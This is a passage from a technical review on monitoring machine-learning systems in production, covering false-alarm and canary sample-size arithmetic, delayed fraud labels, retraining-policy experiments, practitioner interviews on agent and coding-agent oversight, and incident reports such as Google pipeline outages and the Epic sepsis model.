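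The method still needs true labels for a random sample of current cases, and the alerts that investigators check are not a random sample. The monitor also tracks the average error since deployment, which reacts slowly to change. If the error rate is 2% for 100 days and then rises to 4%, the average takes another 34 days to pass 2.5%, even if each day's error rate is known exactly.

### False alarms and the length of a canary

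A significance level that looks strict can still produce many false alarms. If a team tests 100 features every hour at a level of 0.001, the expected number on a day when nothing changes is:

100 × 24 × 0.001 = 2.4

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is about 91%. Related features tend to give false alarms together, so some days are quiet and others have bursts, but the average stays at 2.4. To get about one false alarm in 30 days, the team would need a level of 1 ÷ 72,000, or about 0.000014, and would miss more small changes. Testing once a day at the original level gives one false alarm every ten days on average.

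For a canary release, the main question is how much traffic the new version needs. Let p₁ be the old version's error rate and p₂ the error rate the team wants to be able to detect. With two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of requests in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%:

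n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 13,800

If the service handles 100,000 requests an hour and the canary gets 1% of them, the canary receives 1,000 an hour and needs about 14 hours to collect enough. It would need only about half as many requests if the team compared it with all the remaining traffic, because chance variation in such a large control group is tiny.

Small increases in the error rate take far more requests to detect than large ones. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 requests per version, or just over an hour, while detecting a rise from 2% to 2.25% takes about 52,000, or more than two days. A one-hour canary that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence against a doubling of errors but weak evidence against a small increase.

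### Checking a canary more than once

The calculation assumes that the team tests once, after 14 hours. Most teams would test earlier, to avoid leaving a broken version running overnight. If they repeat an ordinary 5% test every hour and stop at the first significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises with each test, to a little over 20% after 14 tests. This is lower than the roughly 51% that 14 independent tests would give, because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

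Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix tested repeatedly as data arrived to catch faults quickly. The paper's simulation of the false alarms this can cause compared two identical versions 100 times, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two common tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and the Mann–Whitney, gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. A sequential test designed for repeated looks gave none.

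Such tests are called anytime-valid because their guarantee covers every look together:

P(p-value ever falls to 0.05 or below, if nothing has changed) ≤ 0.05

One way to achieve this is to divide the 5% among all possible looks. The first look gets 3.04%, the second gets a quarter of the first's share, the third gets a ninth of it, and so on. The shares add up to 5% even if the looks never end, so a team can check whenever it likes and stop as soon as it finds a fault.

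Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient version of this idea. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it measures the largest gap between two distributions, because a new version can leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays much worse. The method puts a band around each measured distribution and raises an alarm when the two bands separate. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, a band that is valid for a single look extends about 0.014 either side of the measured curve, and the anytime-valid band about 0.028. The anytime-valid band is less precise because it must hold however many times the team looks at the data. If nothing is wrong, the alarm may never sound, so the team can also stop once the test has ruled out any difference large enough to matter.

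In one Netflix canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In another, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old method would have taken 30 minutes or more. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortened such tests further by adjusting for other information about the devices in each group. All of these faults affect measurements that arrive almost immediately.

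### Waiting for labels

Fraud labels arrive much later, and no sequential test can use a label that doesn't exist yet. The earliest time for an accuracy alarm is:

time of the change + label delay + time to collect enough affected cases

Sadeghian and colleagues describe monitoring with delayed labels as having two clocks. Input checks use data from the present time t, while checks that need labels use data from t − τ, where τ is the label delay. A check for corrupted inputs can therefore work within minutes, but an error-rate detector such as DDM or ADWIN can assess today's predictions only after τ.

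Suppose a new fraud model catches 75% of frauds instead of 80%. By the formula for canary size, detecting this drop requires about 1,090 frauds per version. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a canary that receives 1,000 payments an hour gets one fraud an hour and needs about 45 days. With a label delay of 30 days, the result arrives after 75 days, by which time a bank that retrains nightly has replaced the model many times. An even split of all 100,000 payments an hour would collect enough frauds in 22 hours. The bank would still wait 30 days for the labels, though, and half of its customers would have been given the worse model.

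The team also can't shorten the wait by using whichever labels have arrived. A payment counts as genuine only after the full waiting period, so early labels contain too many frauds, and the error rate calculated from them isn't comparable with the rate for older payments. The team can avoid this problem by comparing groups of payments at the same age, and can get some labels sooner by paying people to check a random sample.

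After the alarm, the old model stays in service until a replacement is ready. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report that labels at the bank BGL BNP Paribas typically take 10 days to arrive and that deploying a new model takes another 28. Even if a single label were enough to reveal a change, the bank would keep using the outdated model for 38 days. Simonetto and colleagues found that evaluations that ignore these delays can overstate how well drift detectors limit the loss of performance, by up to 39.86% on the bank's data.

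## Controlled experiments: when to retrain, alert or roll back

Experiments can compare the ways a team might respond to an alarm. Most of these experiments replay a data stream. A program feeds stored or artificial cases to a model one at a time, reveals the labels and counts the errors, so several policies can be tested on exactly the same data.

### Detecting changes that matter

An early comparison of shift detectors shows why an alarm by itself is a weak reason to retrain. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how often each method noticed changes to two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They added noise, rotated images or removed examples of one class, and varied the strength of the change, the share of images it affected and the number of new images, from 10 to 10,000.

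The best method applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probability that an ordinary classifier gave each class. It detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones. Some of the changes it could detect were harmless. When the new images showed familiar objects from different angles, the tests found a clear difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. All the changes altered the mix of images, so the experiments did not cover cases like fraud that looks exactly like normal spending.

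*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) studies data validation at Meta, where models are retrained every few hours or days. It counts a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it then performs worse. Meta's engineers used to get an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%, but so many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. They also couldn't block every doubtful model, because the live model would soon be stale.

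The GATE method groups features that tend to change together and compares each group with the same group on several earlier days, so that a normal Monday doesn't trigger an alert just because it differs from Sunday. On Instagram data, its precision (the share of alerts that were real) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

Creating faults deliberately produces many more test cases with known answers than waiting for models to fail. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) used 60,000 tests for false alarms and 40,000 for missed faults, based on Microsoft's production pipelines. In some tests, the fault was a column of data replaced with a similar one from elsewhere, which doesn't necessarily harm a model.

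### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies for retraining a model: at regular intervals, when the recent error rate passes a threshold, or when the detector ADWIN finds a change in the errors. Each policy could retrain the model only 5, 10 or 20 times per data stream, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement trained. The 3,933 runs used artificial data and records of network attacks and loan defaults.

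On the artificial data, the drift began halfway through 10,000 cases. For models that didn't change between retrainings, the average accuracy after that point was:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

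The simple schedule performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift it did worse, but not by a statistically significant margin. The error-threshold policy often retrained in response to noise and used up its budget before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Slow retraining raised the threshold policy's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the policy had to wait for each retraining to finish before starting another and so still had some budget left when the drift began.

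The schedule's advantage depends partly on the experiment's design. A fixed budget for the whole stream severely penalizes early false alarms, whereas a real team might get a new budget every month. But labels also arrived immediately, and a delay would probably hurt the policies that react to errors more than it would hurt a schedule.

In other runs, the model also made a small update after every labelled case. The choice of policy then made almost no difference, and never retraining did about as well as the rest. These runs used a simple linear model with immediate labels, so the result may not hold for a bank that waits 30 days for fraud labels.

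Dasari considered five real datasets and rejected three, including one of 590,000 card transactions, so the comparison contains no fraud data. In the card dataset, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, but the shift didn't consistently make the model worse. ADWIN also used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. These results are evidence against using this kind of trigger for fraud.

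Theory seems to favour timing retraining to the drift over following a fixed schedule. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) analyses sudden changes mathematically. If the longer the current conditions have lasted, the sooner the team should expect them to end, the best plan is to train at full speed right after each change until the budget runs out. If long-lasting conditions tend to last even longer, it's better to wait before training. In an idealised simulation, training straight after each change cut the average loss by up to 71.8% compared with spreading the same budget evenly. Choosing release times to suit the drift cut it by up to 43.3% compared with regular releases.

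These gains depend on the team noticing every change and having data from the new conditions immediately. Dasari's triggers failed at this step. A team with a reliable signal, such as the announced date of a new payment rule, could reasonably concentrate its retraining after the change, while a team that depends on noisy alarms is probably safer retraining on a schedule.

### A policy with three responses

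Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that can retrain, raise an alert or roll back. It retrains only if three conditions, or gates, hold:

- A detector has signalled drift.
- Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training window of 2,700 cases.
- The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

If the detector signals drift but another gate fails, the policy raises an alert and keeps the current model.

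Each new model goes through a two-stage canary. It first handles 20% of the cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until another 600 have labels. The policy rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted.

A new model that survives these checks must also show some evidence of being better. The policy looks only at cases in the second stage that one model got right and the other got wrong:

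z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) ÷ √(all wins)

The new model stays if z is at least 1. With 34 wins to 26, z is (34 − 26) ÷ √60 ≈ 1.03, so the new model stays. With 33 to 27, z is about 0.77, so the old model is restored.

After a rollback, retraining pauses for up to 1,500 cases if the new model was poor, or up to 5,000 if the data were corrupted. The longer pause ends early after 200 clean cases in a row.

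The researchers scored each policy with one number:

utility = correct predictions − R × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

R is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. If a wrong prediction costs a bank €10 on average and a retraining costs €1,000, R is 100. In one stream, the policy retrained five times, raised about 17 alerts and rolled back twice. These actions deduct about 6 points when R is 1 and about 630 when R is 100, compared with roughly 31,300 correct predictions.

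The experiment used 13 streams of about 18,000 to a million cases, with labels arriving 800 cases late. Eight contained real data on subjects such as electricity, flights, forest cover and poker hands. The other five were versions of real streams to which the researchers had added drift or corruption at known points. There were six baselines:

- never retrain;
- raise alerts but never retrain;
- retrain every 2,700 cases;
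- retrain whenever the detector signals drift;
- do the same, but put each new model through the canary;
- retrain after a signal only if the expected gain is at least the cost.

Sadeghian and colleagues wrote their hypotheses and rules for judging the results before running the experiments. But the original plan wasn't under version control, so only the follow-up experiments have a record showing that the plans came first. The main hypothesis was that the three-response policy would never be meaningfully worse than simpler ones, and would be much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupted.

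### No policy won everywhere

The results didn't support the main hypothesis. When R was 1, retraining every 2,700 cases was best on seven streams, and retraining after every drift signal was best on five. On the poker data, which has little drift, several policies tied. The three-response policy clearly beat detector-triggered retraining on only three streams.

It did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat never retraining, regular retraining and detector-triggered retraining all at once, within these ranges:

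| Stream | Range of R |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption followed by abrupt drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

At least one policy that retrains more often is better below each range, and never retraining is better above it. The four streams come from two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes. The ranges also leave out the baseline that weighs expected gain against cost. The three-response policy beat that baseline on five of the 13 streams when R was 100 and on five when R was 1,000.

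The time between drifts may explain part of the pattern. The policy needs roughly 6,400 cases, about 2,700 to collect enough labels for retraining and another 3,700 for the canary. On streams where the next drift came sooner than that, the policy never clearly beat detector-triggered retraining. It won on two of the three streams that clearly left enough time, but one of those wins reversed when the researchers switched to a different type of model.

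The policy was better at avoiding needless retraining. Over 30 runs on the electricity stream with abrupt drift, it retrained 60 times before the added drift, compared with 510 times for detector-triggered retraining. Some of those retrainings may have been useful, because the original data also drifts.

Rollback was meant to help most with corrupted data. In a follow-up, the researchers corrupted flight data subtly enough that the input checks caught only 0.5% of it. The policy did roll back, but when R was 1 it still scored 25,819 points less than detector-triggered retraining. The researchers attribute this to the label gate, which leaves the policy about 30% fewer examples to train on, and to the type of model they used, which handled flight numbers badly. They had identified both causes on a more obviously corrupted version of the same data.

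The evidence for separate pauses for corruption and poor quality was mixed. On the planned stream, they gave no clear benefit over a single long pause. The researchers then built another stream in which real drift came soon after corruption. The single pause blocked retraining when the drift arrived in all 30 runs, while the separate pauses blocked it in none. Accuracy was 67.0% with separate pauses and 62.5% with a single one. Separate pauses can therefore help, but the researchers chose the timing in this stream to produce that benefit.

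### Why the canary lost

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the canary in two ways with R set to 1. Adding it to detector-triggered retraining lowered utility on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. Removing it from the three-response policy raised utility on 11 streams, by the equivalent of about 1% to 10% of all cases, and lowered it on one. Removing the canary also disabled rollback, which happens only during a canary.

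The canary rejected many models that would have helped, with up to 57 rollbacks in a run. When the evidence was unclear, it kept the old model. This is usually safe for ordinary software, but it was less safe here because the old model had already lost at least five points of accuracy, which was why the three-response policy had started retraining.

The canary was also too short to detect small improvements reliably. With 600 labelled cases, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about two to three percentage points. Detecting a one-point gain would take roughly 1,700 to 6,800 cases, depending on how often the models disagree.

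An R of 1 makes the canary look worse than it might in practice, because it makes extra retraining almost free. On the forest-cover data, the policy retrained 99 times without the canary and about 61 times with it. If retraining is expensive enough, the saving from retraining less often can outweigh the loss of accuracy.

The utility measure also gives every error the same weight, and the streams contain no rare failure that does as much harm as thousands of ordinary errors. A canary is partly meant to catch such failures. On the original electricity stream, removing the canary gained about 1,618 points over nine retrainings, or 180 per new model. Suppose one new model in 500 has a fault as harmful as 100,000 wrong predictions, and the canary always catches it in time. The canary then saves 200 points per model on average, which outweighs the 180 gained by removing it. If only one model in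 1,000 has such a fault, the canary saves 100 points per model, and removing it is better. The experiment can't show which fault rate is closer to reality. Its 30 runs per stream don't help, because they varied only which cases the canary sent to the new model.

The researchers also checked whether the canary protected against bad periods within the streams. When they added it to detector-triggered retraining, the largest drop in accuracy became smaller on six streams and larger on six. They had planned to compare each new model with the old one on the same 5,000 cases, to measure how much harm a bad model does with and without a canary. They cancelled this test because some new models appeared too close to the end of a stream and the plan had no rule for them.

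These results are a good reason not to require every retrained model to beat the old one in a short accuracy test, especially when the old model is already failing. The simulation had no crashes or slow responses, so it provides little evidence about canaries that check for those faults, like the ones at Netflix.

A replayed stream is also simpler than a live service. Every label arrives after the same delay, whatever the model predicted, whereas a bank gets early labels mainly for payments that its model flagged. In a replay, customers and fraudsters also don't react to the new model. Settings are hard to transfer even between streams. Sending 10% of cases to the new model instead of 20% raised utility by 12,384 on one stream and lowered it by 2,945 on another.

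Cautious responses look better in an experiment that measures safety directly. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller that requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates a cautious upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is acceptable, the model stays in use, perhaps with corrections that need few resources. Otherwise, the controller hands cases to people and moves towards rollback or retraining. On two sets of images and an artificial stream, it had almost no safety violations while using moderate resources, and did better than scheduled retraining or the same controller without the error limit. But its rules treat handing cases over as safe, which assumes that enough people are available.

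## Interviews, surveys and reviews: what teams do

In the experiments, a program decided when to retrain, release or restore a model. Engineers who run live systems describe much more manual work. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with 18 engineers responsible for live models in areas such as finance, advertising and autonomous vehicles. The researchers recruited them in the 2021–2022 academic year, so their answers describe work before language-model agents were common.

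### Releases and retraining

Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing new models in stages, usually one to four. Training often ran automatically, but engineers reviewed the results themselves and decided whether to move a model to the next stage. Several first agreed with colleagues on a business measure, such as the share of visitors who subscribe, and promoted a model only if it improved that measure. Getting an idea to all users could take months, by which time customers' behaviour had sometimes changed so much that the idea no longer made sense.

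These staged releases differ from the short, automatic accuracy test that did badly in the experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues. The engineers could weigh several measures and often had a working model to fall back on while they waited, whereas the old model in the experiment was already failing. The popularity of staged releases is therefore consistent with the experiment, but it isn't evidence that they reduce harm, because the interviews include no comparison with teams that release models all at once.

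Engineers chose retraining intervals less carefully. The intervals ranged from an hour to a few months, and nobody described a scientific method for setting them. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". Another's training runs took three to four hours, and each started as soon as the last one finished. Arbitrary schedules may do less harm than they seem to, since a simple schedule beat alarm-triggered retraining under both abrupt and gradual drift in Dasari's experiment. But Shankar and colleagues point out that a team retraining every hour may use new data before anyone has checked it.

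Late labels were a common complaint. An engineer at a finance company waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes got none. One company spent two to three years building a system for people to label live data, and another hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. With 20 labels a day, a team would need about three weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, according to the formula for canary size.

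### Alerts and quick repairs

Most of the engineers monitored their models' inputs and predictions, but they had trouble deciding what should trigger an alert. When the person who had chosen the limits left, colleagues struggled to interpret them. An engineer who worked on recommendations said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. One advertising company was working on a model to hide the types of alert that engineers had rarely acted on. Engineers would see fewer alerts, but they could miss a serious fault that triggered a routine-looking one.

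When a model made a mistake, engineers often added a rule instead of retraining the model. One language model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Fixing the model would have meant relabelling the training data, so the engineer wrote a rule that looked for similar spellings. Another team blocked any reply suggested by its customer-service chatbot that contained a time, because the model invented opening hours. These rules accumulated, and one engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved.

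Five engineers kept an older or simpler model as a fallback. Six used a separate model for each customer, partly so that a failure would affect only one customer. These counts include only engineers who mentioned a practice when answering open-ended questions, so others may do the same. The researchers heard few new themes after the 16th interview, which suggests they found the main practices among engineers like these, but 18 interviews are too few to establish how common each practice is.

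### What teams record

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked more narrowly what information teams record about their systems. They held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants described real incidents, including how they noticed each problem and found its cause.

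| Information the team records | Groups, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Statistics on predictions, such as the share that are positive | 6 |
| Statistics on live inputs, such as missing values | 5 |
| Statistics on actions, such as how often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as the share of visitors who buy something | 4 |
| Rules for plausible feature values | 2 |
| A map of how data moves through the pipeline | 2 |
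| The version of the settings that turn predictions into actions | 1 |

Most groups could therefore see that predictions had changed, but few had a map to help them trace the cause. Only one recorded the version of its decision settings, which a team needs to restore the old alert threshold along with the old model.

Outcomes were also hard to interpret. A new model usually has a small effect on sales, and many other things change at the same time. In three groups, the system's own actions hid the outcomes the team needed. For example, once a system refuses a payment, the team can't see how that payment would have turned out. The researchers rated monitoring in four of the seven groups as early-stage, meaning it was mostly manual and people rarely acted on the results.

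Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. This figure combines teams that have no tools with teams that built their own and may monitor well, so it doesn't measure how many teams neglect monitoring.

### What reviews of publications can show

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues covered 100 academic works and 36 other sources, such as blogs and company reports. It found much more material on accuracy and drift than on fairness and other aspects of responsible use, and little attention to the difficulties practitioners face. A newer review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), covered 94 sources about live systems, 39 of which were websites for monitoring tools.

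The newer review found little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in a live system. One vendor advertised 20–30% faster incident resolution without a formal evaluation to support the figure.

Changes in inputs and predictions were among the most common things to monitor, but only two sources covered concept drift, which can happen without any change in the inputs. The only automatic responses the reviewers found were blocking unacceptable output and retraining the model. The most frequently reported difficulty was finding which part of a system had caused a fault (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30).

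The number of publications is a poor measure of what teams do. A vendor may advertise a function that its customers never switch on, and a company with excellent internal monitoring may publish nothing about it. The newer review includes 94 sources, compared with 136 in the earlier one, because its selection was stricter, not because monitoring declined. The interviews and surveys it includes are better evidence of practice. There are eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720, though some studies used both methods.

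### Why checks are missing

Many models begin in a notebook, an interactive document in which a data scientist runs code in small pieces and looks at each result. If a table is half empty, they can see this and stop. Nobody is watching when the same code later runs automatically, so the team eventually has to write automatic checks to replace the person. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, call this work "oversight debt". They recruited 13 practitioners in Europe through professional networks and social media and interviewed them between December 2024 and March 2025. Nearly a third worked in academia.

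The researchers identified 23 kinds of change that people make when they turn a notebook into a production system. One participant wrote tests that stop the pipeline when the data is too poor to publish. Another set aside web traffic that no model had influenced and used it for retraining, much as Google's engineers had recommended. Participants also set up alerts, such as one for a fall in the number of insurance claims that a system approved automatically. They still compared predictions with those of previous weeks by eye to catch slow declines.

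Some gaps in monitoring had understandable causes. One participant's team couldn't store any of its client's data because it was too sensitive, so user feedback was the main way to detect problems. Another participant described a team that, to save time, didn't tell the operations staff about its development decisions. A changed database query then introduced errors without stopping the pipeline, and the participant thought the damage could have approached millions of euros. The team added alerts afterwards. Participants also worried about the work of maintaining tests, because the technology changes substantially every three or four years and tests written for one framework may need rewriting for the next.

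### Agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected data on agents between April and November 2025. They conducted 20 case studies through interviews, 14 of them on agents in production and six on pilots. They also received 306 survey responses, of which 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so the main percentages have different bases:

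| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 case studies |
| The team uses a model without training it further | 70% | 20 case studies |

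About 23 of the 31 teams (74%) used human evaluation. Pan and colleagues describe these agents as depending mainly on it, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show that it was their main one. Even in a random sample of 31, chance could shift such a percentage by about 15 points either way.

Sixteen of the 20 agents in the case studies followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One of them, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. It can decide how to carry out each task, but it can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks.

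Teams also restricted what agents could change. An agent that investigates software incidents could write bug reports but not alter the live system. Many teams released agents to their own employees first, because employees could spot mistakes more easily and the mistakes did less harm. These restrictions leave fewer external effects to undo but limit how much work agents can take over.

The 15 teams without formal benchmarks relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production. Regulated industries often have no suitable public data, and two teams needed months to collect and label their own. Other teams adapt the agent so much for each customer that no single benchmark would suit every customer. Feedback can also be slow, since a mistake by the insurance agent may be noticed only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money.

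Every case-study team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. Some teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge made with high confidence.

Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because their prompts, harnesses and evaluations depended on the old models' behaviour, so upgrades broke their workflows. These teams needed the old models for everyday work, rather than as fallbacks kept in reserve.

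The study can't show that step limits make agents succeed, because it left out agents that teams had abandoned, and those may have had the same limits. Its figures are also dated. The teams were using models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and may have allowed more steps since then as models improved. The researchers warn against treating the numbers as "fixed prevalence estimates". *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), which examines public reports on 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, still finds human approval among the most widely used safeguards.

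### How developers supervise coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what human supervision involves. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers supervised the agent mostly before and after it worked. Beforehand, they listed actions the agent must not take, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because small tasks finished quickly. When an agent went wrong, correcting it partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

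Reviewing was tiring because agents produced so much code, and each correction could introduce changes elsewhere that needed another review. Developers therefore took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed its summary of the changes. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is risky if nobody checks that the tests ran, as with the outdated command in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues.

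One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. Developers also checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One who was working on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

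These developers were experienced and had generous budgets for using models, so they may supervise agents better than most people. They also gave agents fairly small tasks. Skipping supervision during a run would be more dangerous if the agent worked for hours and could affect a live system.

### Written guidance and reported practice

Practice in general is probably less thorough than these accounts suggest. People may describe what they intend to do, or be honestly mistaken, like the Google teams that discovered missing tests only during their interviews. Researchers also found many participants through their own contacts, and people with a working system are more likely to agree to talk about it. With that in mind, the main differences between guidance and reported practice are:

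| Guidance | What teams report | Reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions in a canary and act on the result automatically | Staged releases are common, but people decide | Several measures matter, including business results |
| Measure how quickly a model ages before choosing a retraining interval | Engineers choose intervals by convenience | A fixed schedule is simple to run |
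| Tune alerts until few are false | Alerts are common, but engineers ignore many | Nobody knows the right limits, and the people who set them leave |
| Test on stored examples before release | Most case-study teams have no formal benchmark for their agents | Data is scarce and expensive, and customers' needs differ |
| Monitor each step an agent takes | Developers rarely watch coding agents at work | Tasks are short, and corrections partway through often fail |

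*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on safety and security, recommends canary releases for agents, with automatic rollback if, for example, data leaks or the pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. Such a canary suits a service with many users better than a small one. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 43% of agents served only hundreds of users. If an agent has 500 users, a 5% canary covers 25 people, too few to reveal anything but a severe fault. Starting with employees and requiring approval for important actions may protect a small service better.

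*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends automatic alerts for repeated failed steps, regular expert inspection of sampled runs and a way for users to report failures. Teams could adopt all three without a person watching every run. It also recommends correcting agents during a task, which the coding developers found unreliable. They could usually start again easily, because the agent had only changed code that nobody was using yet. A bank couldn't restart its fraud agent as easily, so it has more reason to catch a mistake while the agent is working.

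## Incident reports: failures that passed testing

Incident reports are the best evidence on faults that get past a team's checks. Interviews are a good source on how teams check their systems, but a weak one on these faults. The largest published record of incidents for a single machine-learning system appears to be Google's.

### Outages in one Google pipeline

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to study outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous pipelines. They asked whether each failure came from machine learning, and whether it came from the difficulty of coordinating many computers. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with coordination.

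The counts are available only second-hand. Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, reports 96 failures, of which 60 were not directly related to machine learning, leaving 36 (37.5%). In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a set of slides, the Google engineer McGlohon (2021) puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40%. The machine-learning share is roughly a third in both accounts, and the figures differ perhaps because some failures involved machine learning without being inherent to it.

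The typical causes are also common in other large software. Huyen mentions scheduler errors and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon adds overloaded servers and releases that engineers had not validated properly. At the bank, for example, the scheduler might start computing features before the day's payments have arrived.

McGlohon's advice is therefore mostly ordinary engineering. It includes an easily overlooked recommendation to keep spare capacity for clearing backlogs and decide in advance which work to do first. If the bank's pipeline stops for ten hours and can process data only 25% faster than it arrives, it will need 40 hours after the repair to clear the backlog, because it catches up by only 15 minutes every hour. If it could process data twice as fast as it arrives, it would need ten hours.

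Machine learning probably causes more than a third of all faults, because the record includes only outages that somebody noticed. People notice when a scheduler stops, but a model that has become slightly worse may go unreported. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warned that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public". Huyen expected the share to rise as tools for the ordinary problems improved. The record covers only one company's pipeline and ends by 2020.

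### A sepsis model that ran without a fault

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released the Epic sepsis model, which estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, as intended, so an outage record would show no failure.

The weakness of Epic's sepsis model became widely known when researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with patient outcomes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model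 has an AUROC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Some of the correct alerts came too late to be useful. Only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, triggered an alert and had not already received timely antibiotics.

Epic's own tests had shown better results largely because of how they labeled sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises when a doctor orders antibiotics can look accurate in such a test, although the doctor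 learns nothing new from it. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would also miss even more cases of sepsis. It wouldn't change the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

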